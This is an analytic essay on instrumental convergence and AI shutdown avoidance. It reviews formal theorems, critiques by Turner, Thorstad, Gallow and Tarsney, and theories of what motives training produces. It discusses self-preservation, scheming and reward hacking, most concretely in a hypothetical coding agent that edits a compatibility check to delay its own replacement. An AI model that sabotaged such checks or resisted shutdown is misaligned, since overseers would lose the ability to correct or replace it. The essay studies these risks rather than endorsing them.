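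The agent now arrives at a new state. One action there always leads to a shutdown state, also new, where the agent collects one last reward. The other actions lead to other new states. Some of these are what Krakovna and Kramar call *recurrent states*, which the agent can return to again and again. We can call them "rooms", since the simplest example is a room where the agent can stay indefinitely.

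A room's advantage over shutdown is that the agent can collect its reward many times. Its *discounted visit count* V adds up the agent's visits, multiplying each by γ for every step of delay after the first. If the agent can enter a room on its first step and stay there, the count is

V = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

or 10 if γ is 0.9. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for any room that the agent can reach and revisit with certainty, however far away it is.

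### The swap and the bound

Take a training-compatible reward vector for which shutdown is strictly the best action in the new state. Call the reward of the shutdown state r_off and the reward of some room r_room, and suppose that V for this room is greater than 1. Shutting down is worth r_off, while going to the room and revisiting it is worth V × r_room. (Both totals carry another factor of γ for the first step, which makes no difference to the comparison.) Since shutdown is better,

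r_off > V × r_room ≥ r_room.

The second step uses the assumption that rewards are never negative. Now swap the two rewards and leave all the others alone. Shutting down is worth only r_room, and going to the room is worth V × r_off. Since V is greater than 1 and r_off is positive,

V × r_off > r_off > r_room.

Shutdown is therefore no longer optimal. The same swap works for every room with V greater than 1, so n such rooms give n ways to redirect the agent.

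Turner and Tadepalli's other two conditions are that the swapped vectors are still training-compatible and that they are all different. According to Krakovna and Kramar, the first holds because a swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited in training. The second holds because we can tell from a swapped vector which swap was made, and undo it to recover the original. Before the swap, shutdown has a higher reward than any of the n rooms, so afterwards the room that received shutdown's reward has the highest reward of the n.

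The counting theorem then implies that, in every orbit within the training-compatible set, shutdown is strictly the best action for at most 1/(n+1) of the goals. Avoiding shutdown is therefore at least as good for n/(n+1) of them or more. This lower bound is 1/2 with one suitable room, 3/4 with three, and 99.9% with 999. Increasing γ can raise the bound by bringing more distant rooms above the threshold of V = 1. For example, a room that takes 30 steps to reach has a visit count of about 0.47 if γ is 0.9, but about 75 if γ is 0.99.

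### A worked example

Suppose the agent can go straight to any of three rooms and stay there, or shut down. With γ at 0.9, each room's reward counts ten times and the shutdown reward counts once. Let the four rewards be 1, 2, 3 and 40. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign them to the three rooms and shutdown. We hold the rewards of the training states fixed.

| Where the 40 goes | Assignments | Value of shutting down | Value of the best room |
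|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | 40 | 30 |
| One of the rooms | 18 | At most 3 | 400 |

Shutdown is best in 6 of the 24 assignments, and avoiding it is best in the other 18, which meets the bound of 3/4 exactly. Swapping the 40 with each room's reward in turn changes each of the 6 assignments into three where avoiding shutdown is best, which gives the other 18.

With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, shutdown is never best. Even if shutdown gives the reward of 4, the agent can get 30 by collecting the reward of 3 ten times instead. In this environment, shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times any other. The bound is therefore a worst case, and for many sets of rewards the agent should always avoid shutdown.

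This second result depends on counting the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent stays in the shutdown state forever and keeps collecting its reward, so shutdown would be best whenever it is assigned the reward of 4, which again happens in 6 of the 24 assignments. The strength of the tendency depends on which convention is used, but the bound of 3/4 holds under both.

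An agent that ignored its rewards and picked one of the four actions at random would also avoid shutdown 75% of the time, because three of the actions lead elsewhere. If something blocked the way to the rooms, an agent pursuing a goal would look for another route, whereas an agent choosing at random would find one only by chance. Avoiding shutdown when that only requires choosing a different action is much weaker evidence of danger than overcoming obstacles to stay on.

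### Where the proof uses the generalisation assumption

Krakovna and Kramar define f(θ) as a policy that is optimal for θ on the training data. This definition constrains only what the policy does in training states, but the agent decides whether to shut down in a state it never visited in training. Two policies that act identically in every training state could both satisfy the definition, even if one avoids shutdown in the new state and the other always shuts down.

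The proof nevertheless moves from "shutdown is not optimal for θ in the new state" to "the policy does not choose shutdown there", which requires the policy to be optimal in the new state too. The proof assumes step 3 of the argument from training to power-seeking when it gives the agent the same goal θ in the new state, and step 4 when it assumes that the agent finds and takes the best action for θ. Krakovna and Kramar list among their assumptions that the agent learns a goal, but they do not separately list that it pursues the goal competently in new situations.

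Interpreting f as a training algorithm raises another difficulty. A difference in reward that never shows up in training cannot affect the policy, as with the two possible rewards in the original CoinRun levels. Swapping the rewards of a room and the shutdown state would therefore not change what the agent does, and the first condition for retargetability would fail, as it does for DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The swap matters only if θ is a goal that the agent already has and applies to unfamiliar states.

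*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Krakovna and Kramar's result as replacing one idealisation, optimality, with another, training-compatibility. But the proof still assumes optimality in the state where the agent makes its choice.

How much this matters depends on how hard it is to avoid shutdown. Suppose each of the three rooms lies at the end of a path requiring ten correct moves, and any mistake shuts the agent down. With γ at 0.9, the visit count for each room falls to about 3.9. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 40, an optimal agent still avoids shutdown in 75% of assignments. A less competent agent might have the same goals, and therefore the same best actions, but make each correct move with a probability of only 0.9. It would complete the path about 35% of the time, so it would avoid shutdown in only about 26% of cases across all the assignments.

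The theorem is more informative about an agent that does pursue its goal competently. If the other assumptions hold, we can predict that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown without knowing which training-compatible goal it has learned. This formalises step 5 of the argument for one kind of choice. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises the conclusion as a claim that one can construct settings in which agents are very likely to be averse to shutdown. The theorem does not establish how often real situations resemble those settings.

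### The other assumptions

Besides finite numbers of states and actions, Krakovna and Kramar make five simplifying assumptions, and they call for work on how likely these are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training selects this goal at random, with equal probability, from the training-compatible set.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor γ is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state that it visited in training.

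The second assumption turns a count of goals into a probability. There is no uniform distribution over an unbounded set of reward vectors, but the argument only needs the members of each orbit to be equally likely. If they are not, the bound can fail. In the example with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 40, if each of the six assignments favouring shutdown is ten times as likely as each of the others, the six have a combined weight of 60, against 18 for the other 18. The probability of avoiding shutdown then falls from 75% to 18/78, or about 23%. If each of the six were only three times as likely, the probability would be 50%.

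We have good reason to expect unequal weights. A reward vector gives each state its own number, and permuting the numbers treats all unvisited states as interchangeable, but trained networks tend to respond in similar ways to similar situations. Most reward vectors that fit CoinRun's training levels don't favor running right in the altered levels, because fitting the training levels doesn't constrain the rewards in the altered ones. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained still ran right in the altered levels.

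Training could similarly make shutdown more or less likely. Rewarding a model for accepting staged shutdowns may make it more likely to learn goals that favour accepting a real one. Rewarding only uninterrupted work might have the opposite effect. If each shutdown-favouring assignment in the example were a tenth as likely as the others, the agent would avoid shutdown about 97% of the time. Neither the theorem nor the number of goals on each side determines which probabilities are right.

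The sign of the rewards matters because the agent stops accumulating them once it shuts down. If the four rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutting down loses the agent at most 4, while staying in any room loses it at least 10. Shutdown is then best in all 24 assignments. It was never best with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are the same rewards with 5 added to each. An agent whose goal is mainly to avoid negative rewards might therefore have good reason to accept shutdown, if it receives no more of them once it is off.

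The last assumption in the list rules out going back from the new state to familiar ones, which ensures that training has not fixed the reward of any room the agent might go to. The proof also needs an assumption about going from familiar states to the new one, because the training-compatible set contains only goals for which the agent's training actions were the best available. Suppose that in training there was a door to the new state, which the agent never opened, and that staying where it was had a total value of 100. If a room beyond the door had a reward of 40, going there would be worth 400, or 324 after two steps of discounting. Opening the door would have been the better choice, so the training-compatible set contains no goal that gives a room that reward.

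Only the six assignments that give the 40 to shutdown fit, since going through the door would then be worth at most 32.4. All six favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar correctly argue that the swap leaves the rewards received in training unchanged, but this does not show that the agent's choices in training remain optimal. This problem does not arise if no action in training could have led to the new states, as when the altered CoinRun levels are entirely separate from the training levels. Otherwise, an opportunity that the agent passed up in training is evidence about its goal, and the count has to reflect that evidence.

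The most basic assumption is that the agent learns a goal. Krakovna and Kramar represent this goal as a reward function. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the power-seeking theorems in reinforcement learning depend on goals having this form, specifically a discounted sum of rewards over time. An agent may have another kind of goal, or its behaviour in the new state may not come from a goal at all.

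Suppose the agent in the worked example always pressed the leftmost of four buttons in training, because that was the rewarded one, and now does the same out of habit. It avoids shutdown in all 24 assignments if the leftmost button in the new state leads to a room, and in none if that button leads to shutdown, because the habit does not depend on the rewards of the states that the buttons lead to. This is Turner and Tadepalli's stubborn procedure, and the bound of 3/4 does not apply to it. An observer could still attribute a training-compatible goal to the agent and correctly calculate that most such goals favour staying on, but to predict what the agent will do, the observer would have to know which button it is used to pressing.

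## How far convergence depends on the way an AI chooses plans

Some people expect advanced AI to be dangerous however it makes its choices, because they think almost any plan for achieving something very difficult would harm people if carried out. Zack M. Davis made this claim in a group discussion and described instrumental convergence as a fact about possible plans rather than about AI psychology. If he is right, nobody has to show that a goal attributed to a model in training persists in new situations. The claim also assumes competence, because it only concerns plans that succeed.

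### Bensinger's random plan

Rob Bensinger gave a fuller version in 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from AI.) Imagine drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in a formal language, with more weight on shorter ones. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some technological feat far beyond human ability. Bensinger's example is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer. He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

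1. Anything that can achieve such a feat has usually gained enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats.
3. Our bodies, and the food, water and air we need, are resources. We are also a potential threat, since we could build a rival AI.

Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are harmless but thinks the vast majority are not. He thinks this is hard to believe only because nearly all the impressive plans we have seen came from humans, who have similar values and ways of thinking.

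AI systems do not draw plans at random, so applying the thought experiment to them requires a further premise. Bensinger assumes that current machine learning will produce systems whose plans resemble random ones more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation. He argues that human plans are usually safe because they are weak or because human brains produced them, and that advanced AI will have neither safeguard. Training a system to imitate people would not supply the safeguard of a human brain, because a system can predict people without thinking like them, just as it can predict clouds without being a cloud.

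### Turner's reply

Alexander Turner, who proved many of the power-seeking theorems, replied in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026) that nobody can predict danger from advanced AI without assuming something about how the AI selects plans. He does not argue that advanced AI will be safe. By "AI psychology" he means anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and optimisation algorithms.

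Turner first separates two claims that are easy to confuse. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*. Davis and Bensinger instead claim that most *plans* that would achieve a given hard goal involve dangerous behaviour, which Turner calls "success-conditioned convergence". Either claim could be true without the other. For example, most goals might give an AI some reason to avoid shutdown even if many harmless plans would complete a particular scientific project.

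Turner imagines standing for a few minutes in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to a room of apples and the other to a room of bananas. The doors prevent him from eating both fruits, whatever he wants or however he thinks, but they do not determine whether he chooses the apples, the bananas or the hallway. Similarly, the world determines which plans are available to an AI and how likely each is to succeed, but the AI's way of choosing determines which one it adopts.

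Turner represents this way of choosing as a function that takes the set of available plans and returns one of them. When people say that the danger is in the task itself, he thinks they are tacitly assuming this function:

f_pure-success(Plans) = the plan in Plans with the highest probability of success.

If dangerous plans work best, this function returns a dangerous plan. A second function, f_safe-success, has a correct safety constraint, so it never returns a dangerous plan, but its plans may succeed less often. The *alignment tax* is the difference between the two functions' probabilities of success. Suppose the best plan for developing a drug has a 90% chance of success but involves deceiving regulators, and the best honest plan has a 75% chance. The tax is then 15 percentage points. Its size depends on how well each plan would work in the world, so it doesn't show whether a particular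 AI would accept the lower chance of success.

For some tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, the tax is as high as it can be because no safe plan exists, so the danger comes from the task itself. If the tax is zero, a safe plan works as well as any other, and any danger comes from how the AI chooses plans. Most tasks fall in between. Turner points out that the argument that companies will deploy AIs that won't accept the tax, because they are more profitable, is itself an argument about which kinds of AI there will be.

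Both kinds of convergence also require a probability distribution. For instrumental convergence, we need to know which goals are likely and how an AI gets from a goal to a plan. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem makes an assumption about the step from goal to plan, namely that the AI uses a decision procedure we can redirect by swapping rewards. For success-conditioned convergence, we need to know which of the successful plans an AI is likely to choose.

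Suppose 1,000 plans would succeed at some task and 990 of them are lethal. An AI that picks one at random will pick a lethal plan 99% of the time. Another AI considers the same plans at random, but accepts every harmless plan it comes to and only one in a thousand of the lethal ones. It will end up with a lethal plan about 9% of the time. Bensinger's procedure, which favours short plans and discards those that fail, is a third way of choosing, and we would need a reason to think that real AIs choose like that.

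A commenter on the essay objected that "psychology" in Turner's sense is just a probability distribution over policies, which need not describe anything about an AI's internal workings. That definition makes Turner's main claim hard to deny, since any prediction of what an AI will probably do implies such a distribution. But it leaves open how much we need to know about the AI to make a good prediction.

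### When counting is enough

Another commenter on Turner's essay argued that we might need to know very little about how an AI chooses plans. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an opening and someone closes a sliding door across it, almost exactly half of the particles will be on each side, because nearly all the possible arrangements are split almost evenly. If each particle is equally likely to be on either side, the chance of finding more than 55% of them on the left is about 14% with 100 particles, but less than one in 10²² with 10,000, and a real container holds vastly more. We can predict this outcome without knowing anything about the person who closes the door, although in principle a device could track the particles and move the door rapidly so that they passed in only one direction.

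The commenter suggested that AI might be similar. If almost every computer program that leads to mind uploads would also kill humanity, that could be a good first explanation of why a particular AI killed humanity. The commenter had no firm view on whether the analogy holds, but argued that Turner cannot refute it merely by observing that an AI *could* favour the harmless programs, since the tracking device is also possible in principle.

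Turner replied that even if most such programs are lethal, we should blame the way we generate a distribution over them, not the programs themselves. He added that how much psychology matters may depend on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter agreed that a disaster would reflect how people had generated the program, but thought blaming the space of programs could still be reasonable shorthand, as it is with the gas.

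People still disagree about how the number of dangerous successful plans for every safe one compares with how strongly real AIs would favour the safe ones. In the example with 1,000 plans, there were 99 lethal plans for every harmless one, but the second AI was 1,000 times more likely to accept a harmless plan, so it usually chose a harmless one. If there were a million lethal plans for every harmless one, the same AI would choose a lethal plan about 99.9% of the time. Nobody has measured either quantity for a task like whole-brain emulation.

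Counting works for the gas because how people ordinarily close doors has nothing to do with where the particles are. Training is different because developers reward or discourage behaviour partly according to how safe it seems. But they can only respond to plans that a model produces in training, and Bensinger expects nearly everything we want from an AI doing novel science to lie outside its training distribution. A tendency to reject dangerous plans will therefore protect people only if it generalises too. Bensinger thinks a safe AI would need internal machinery that restricts it to a much narrower range of plans, so he and Turner agree that the way an AI chooses plans matters. Turner also allows for a weaker conjecture, that training hard for success tends to produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many dangerous plans. This conjecture is about the effects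 of training, so experiments could provide evidence for or against it.

### Thorstad on what the theorems leave out

Thorstad argues that even if a model keeps its goal in new situations and pursues it competently, that is far from enough to lead to catastrophe. Like Gallow, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to agents from the claim that they will pursue power.

Predictions of catastrophe need a stronger claim than either, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world, even if they could. Showing that an AI has some misaligned goals is not enough either, because an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green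 tea would be misaligned but would pose little threat to humanity.

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorem to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The first is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown. This helps explain why people might be unable to stop an AI that was trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. Even an agent that sought power in their sense might want it for a benign purpose, such as saving whales.

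One possible reply is that an agent that stops people from switching it off has taken an important form of control from them, even if it means well. *The Veto Variable* develops this point. An AI that cared about human welfare would have reason not to kill people, but it could still gain by preventing them from ever overriding it, and it could do so without harming anyone. The argument applies only to an agent that treats its goal as settled and does not expect human correction to help it. An agent that is unsure of its goal or expects to make mistakes may have good reason to preserve oversight.

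Thorstad's second objection uses a variation on the shutdown problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. In each of these states, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If 97 Dreamland states replaced shutdown in the earlier example with three rooms, the agent would have 100 places to stay, and the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 97% of the possible reward assignments. By the same reasoning that predicted shutdown avoidance, a patient agent would usually go to Dreamland.

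Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then they have an easy solution to the problem they were worried about. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the Dreamland states as much the same. That reply seems right, but it abandons the counting of states that supported the case for shutdown avoidance. An agent could still have a reason to avoid shutdown if it wants something in the outside world, such as more paperclips. Staying active in the world might help it get more of them, while counting sheep in Dreamland would help no more than being off. This reason depends on what the agent wants, so counting states alone cannot establish it.

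The third objection is that the theorem counts goals the agent does not have. Suppose Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values the outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. These values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. But Thorstad is not 75% likely to commit a crime, or even lucky to have decent values, because genes, upbringing and moral learning made the other assignments very unlikely. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent AI would also be able to learn that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

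A defender can answer that we know far more about how upbringing shapes people than about how training shapes AI. Being able to learn what people value also differs from being motivated to act on it. As evidence that language models handle badly specified goals sensibly, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that it could recognise the problem when asked about it, but it is much weaker evidence of what a more capable model would do with a real opportunity.

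### Gallow on random desires

Gallow grants more to Bostrom than Thorstad does. Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent is perfectly rational, and that we know so little about its desires that we should treat them as random. We assign each complete way the world could go a number representing how much the agent would like it. Gallow assumes that these numbers all have the same expected value, that each is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount, and that learning one number gives us no information about the others.

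Given any two options, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either one, even if one is to gain power and the other is to give it up. The value of each option is an average of numbers that are as likely to be high as low, so either option is equally likely to have the higher value.

Some options are nevertheless more likely than others to be the best of several. Gallow finds three such biases:

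- **Predictable results.** An option with many possible outcomes averages many independent numbers, so its value tends to be middling. An option with a certain outcome is more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.
- **More choices later.** Suppose the agent can take today's prize or wait for another, and there will be ten prizes in all. If its liking for each is random, there is only a one in ten chance that it likes the first best, so it will wait 90% of the time.
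- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change its desires in a way that will lead it to choose *a*. It has two possible outcomes to choose from if it keeps its desires and only one if it changes them. If the numbers for all three outcomes come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time.

None of these is a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent with random desires will probably play. A choice can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely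 to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to choose either.

Readers of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the equal odds apply to any two complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence concerns early steps that many plans share. With the ten prizes, the agent is equally likely to prefer any plan to any other, yet nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. Improving technology might be a similar first step. One commenter proposed a model in which an agent changes the world by making many small edits to a list of numbers. It can edit them by 0.01 at a time from the start, or use its first step to improve technology and then edit them by 0.1 at a time. The commenter thought most agents would start with technology.

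Gallow replied that more plans may begin with gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance. These two biases would have opposite effects, and Gallow did not know which would be stronger. The commenter answered that we can remove both by making every result certain and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it gains power.

In that version, the answer depends on Gallow's assumption that the numbers are independent. If they are, technology gives the agent no advantage, because each first step leads to the same number of futures and is equally likely to lead to the agent's favourite. But if the agent values similar worlds similarly, larger edits let it reach a wider range of values, and technology will usually help. Other commenters rejected the independence assumption for this reason, and real goals do seem to have this structure. An agent that likes a world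 with 1,000 paperclips will normally like a world with 1,001 about as much. Gallow's result is therefore a good reply to someone who derives power-seeking from complete ignorance of an agent's goals, but it is less informative about agents whose goals have some structure.

*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid distributions over goals by relying on Omohundro's point that shutdown gets in the way of any goal that requires an agent to keep running. This shows that an agent with such a goal has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but not how strong the incentive is. The paper concedes Gallow's point that we can't predict the agent's behavior without knowing that strength.

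Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it, abandons this goal on Monday night, and turns down a slice on Tuesday. It never fails to pursue a goal that it has, because by Tuesday the goal is gone. One objection is that an agent can use its present goal to evaluate the future. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time can foresee that abandoning this goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which is a reason to keep it. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent cares about the outcome itself or only about satisfying the goals it has at the time. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental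 paper on language models, concludes that the safety concern remains despite the timing problem and Gallow's critique, but that they change what evidence is needed to support it.

### Tarsney on absolute power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney also considers rational agents with random goals, but does not assume that how much an agent likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another. In the paper, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

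In the simplest case, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first situation over the second because the first allows everything the second does and more. Survival is roughly such a case, because an agent that survives can usually bring about what would have happened after its destruction by doing nothing. If the range of possible outcomes expands in every direction, as it might when an agent gains money or computing power that helps with any project, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will want the larger range and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

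But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of any two an agent is more likely to choose, unless we know more about its goals. The proof compares two abilities. With four possible outcomes, the first ability lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. Which is better depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes:

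| What the agent values | Value of ruling out one outcome | Value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. If we don't know an agent's goals, we cannot say which of these gives it more of the power it is likely to want.

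Absolute power avoids this problem. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get whatever it liked best, so no situation could be better for it. Near-absolute power would be almost as good. Tarsney concludes that convergence is much more predictive if future AIs have a good chance of gaining such power. It may be of little use for predicting how AIs behave in a world like ours, where even the most powerful agents cannot control everything and trying to gain power is often risky.

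Even then, the agent's alternatives matter, as they did for Carlsmith's employee. Suppose an agent values absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it expects 0.9 from cooperating with people, it should try to take over only when its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough.

Someone worried about catastrophe can reply that we do not need precise predictions. Tarsney agrees that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent AI would be more than enough to worry about, but thinks it would be most useful to know how likely such an AI is to seek power when success is doubtful and failure would have serious consequences, which would require a well-supported probability distribution over its goals.

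An AI might also dislike seeking power, regardless of whether power would help it achieve its other goals. If we knew nothing about its goals, we would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to be attracted to it, so allowing for both possibilities would not necessarily remove the overall tendency to seek power. We know more about a trained model, because its developers may have trained it to avoid seeking power. How much this changes the prediction depends on whether the aversion persists when the model has a real opportunity to gain power.

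## Kinds of trained model and what each would do in new situations

Models with different motives can behave identically throughout training, because training rewards behavior regardless of motive. The difference may appear only in situations that training did not cover. For example, developers might train a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, on programming tasks. They might reward it for the number of automated tests its code passes, plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network that estimates how much people would like the result.

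A company now uses this agent to maintain its software. While fixing a bug, the agent reads that a newer model will take over its job on Friday if the newer model passes a compatibility check. The agent has permission to edit the check, so it could make the newer model fail and delay its own replacement. It never had such an opportunity in training. We can't tell from its training record alone whether it will take this one, but we can derive predictions from several theories about what training produces.

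### Motives that lead to the same behaviour

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out one such theory in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside it that influence its actions. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it reach for any rubbish it sees. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the pattern. They call this strengthening *selection*. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours whichever actions it predicts will lead to some result. As with an attributed goal, nothing inside the model has to resemble a desire.

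For the coding agent, the chain of causes looks like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → selection → long-term power

Selection comes before power because only the patterns that training has strengthened will influence what the model does once people are relying on it. An agent can aim at almost any link in this chain and still earn high reward. To gain power after deployment, for example, it first needs selection, which requires reward, which requires passing tests. In 2026, Mallen clarified the theory by sorting the most strongly selected motivations according to where their aim lies in the chain:

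- *Fitness-seekers* aim at selection itself, or at something just before it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at something that comes after selection, and want selection because it will give them the power to get it.
- *Kludges* combine several aims from earlier in the chain, such as passing tests and flattering the user, in proportions that earn high reward on the training tasks.

All of these models would cheat in the same situations. If a faulty test accepts only a wrong answer, each will write code that gives that answer. An agent that wanted to write the code its developers intended would give the right answer and lose the reward, so faulty tests select against the motivation the developers wanted. Mallen thinks people often see a model exploit such flaws, which is known as *reward hacking*, without asking which motivation is responsible. Yet the motivation could greatly affect what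 a more powerful model would do.

### Fitness-seekers

A *reward-seeker* is a fitness-seeker that seeks as much reward as possible on the current *episode*, the set of actions that training scores together. If the episode ends when the agent fixes the bug, a reward-seeker has nothing to gain from keeping its job after Friday, so it would probably leave the check alone.

We can only be moderately confident of this, partly because the company may not be giving the agent any reward at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that a reward-seeker might then act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. Episode length also matters. If the agent treats all its months of maintenance work as one long episode, losing its job on Friday would mean losing the reward for everything afterwards, so it would have a reason to make the check fail.

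Another kind of fitness-seeker, the *influence-seeker*, wants its current cognitive patterns to keep influencing what the deployed AI does. Staying deployed is close to its final goal, so it would want to delay its replacement even if it had no other use for power. It would still have to weigh the risk that someone would notice the edit and replace the model sooner. Developers might distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an *honest test*, in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept the offer, but an influence-seeker would refuse so that the developers would still deploy it.

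Mallen's essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), describes most fitness-seekers as safer than schemers. People could often give them what they want without giving up much, and they have less reason to cooperate with one another. For example, one reward-seeking copy of a model would report another copy's misbehaviour if that earned it reward. But a sufficiently capable reward-seeker might still take control of whatever determines its reward, to be sure of getting it. Its goal might also change during deployment, such as if one copy adopted an ambitious goal and spread it to others through a shared memory.

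According to Redwood Research, the misbehaviour of current models is "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Tests for reward-seeking have had mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect that vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) could not reproduce in the open model Olmo 3.

### Schemers

A schemer behaves well in training so that it will have power later, which it wants in order to pursue some other goal. Suppose the coding agent secretly wants to maximize the number of paperclips in the distant future. Being replaced would end its access to the company's computers, so it has a reason to prevent its replacement, and we could predict this without knowing that its goal involves paperclips.

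Instrumental convergence therefore applies more directly to schemers than to any other type. But an observer who judged a schemer by its training record would probably attribute the wrong goal to it, such as passing tests. In a new situation, the schemer competently pursues its actual goal rather than the one the observer attributed to it.

We can be less sure that a schemer would edit this particular check than that it would want to stay. It might leave the check alone because the gain is small, because it expects the newer model to share its goal, or because it suspects the developers planted the opportunity as a trap. A schemer that mistook a trap for a real opportunity might give itself away, and the developers could then try to train the scheming out of it.

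A schemer may not have the same long-term goal in every context either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes but has done so to protect animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid harm in others. It may always have both goals, with the context determining which one affects its behaviour.

### Kludges

A kludge has no single goal that we could use to predict what it will do about the check. Suppose the coding agent's main motives are to make failing tests pass, match the style of the surrounding code and write summaries that users like. If the newer model fails the compatibility check because of a small bug, the agent may fix the bug out of habit and so speed up its own replacement. None of its motives concerns avoiding replacement, and it has never learned to treat that as a way of passing tests.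 An observer who thought its goal was to get as much code as possible through its tests might have wrongly inferred that it would want to avoid being replaced.

Mallen argues that a kludge tuned to perform well in training is unlikely to pursue highly unprecedented strategies competently. This is plausible for a strategy in which the model copies itself to another company's computers and hides there for months, because training would not have given it motives suited to the many unfamiliar steps. The argument is less reassuring about the compatibility check, because editing a test is routine work for a coding agent and only the purpose would be new.

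*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* acknowledges that some mixtures of motives could also include one that favours taking power when an opportunity arises. If we knew the agent was a kludge, we could be fairly confident that it would not devise an elaborate plan to stay in its job. But we would need to know its particular motives to predict what it would do with an easy opportunity to take power.

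There are arguments both for and against expecting training to produce kludges. Narrow habits do badly whenever training introduces a new kind of task, which favours motives that apply everywhere, such as seeking reward. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL* (2026), sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very unlikely at the start. But developers might use only a handful of reward functions, and then one narrow motive for each could be enough. Training also stops well short of perfecting a model's behaviour, so habits from earlier stages can survive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to test arguments like these by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

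### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith pointed out in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness* (2023) that people often picture an AI as having a *goal slot* and a separate engine for pursuing whatever goal is in the slot. The engine includes the AI's knowledge of the world and its planning skill. Changing the goal would redirect the engine without making it less effective. Carlsmith calls such an AI *cleanly* goal-directed. In a *messily* goal-directed AI, the appearance of a goal comes from a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, with no clear line between what the AI wants, believes and can do.

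Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in between. They can often reason their way through a new task, but they also grab a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. A bond trader may rely on instincts that would lead to bad trades in cryptocurrency markets. Explicit planning is more useful for coping with many different environments, and local habits are more useful when an agent has to act quickly in a few familiar ones. Even very advanced AIs will have limited resources and experience, so Carlsmith expects some messiness to remain.

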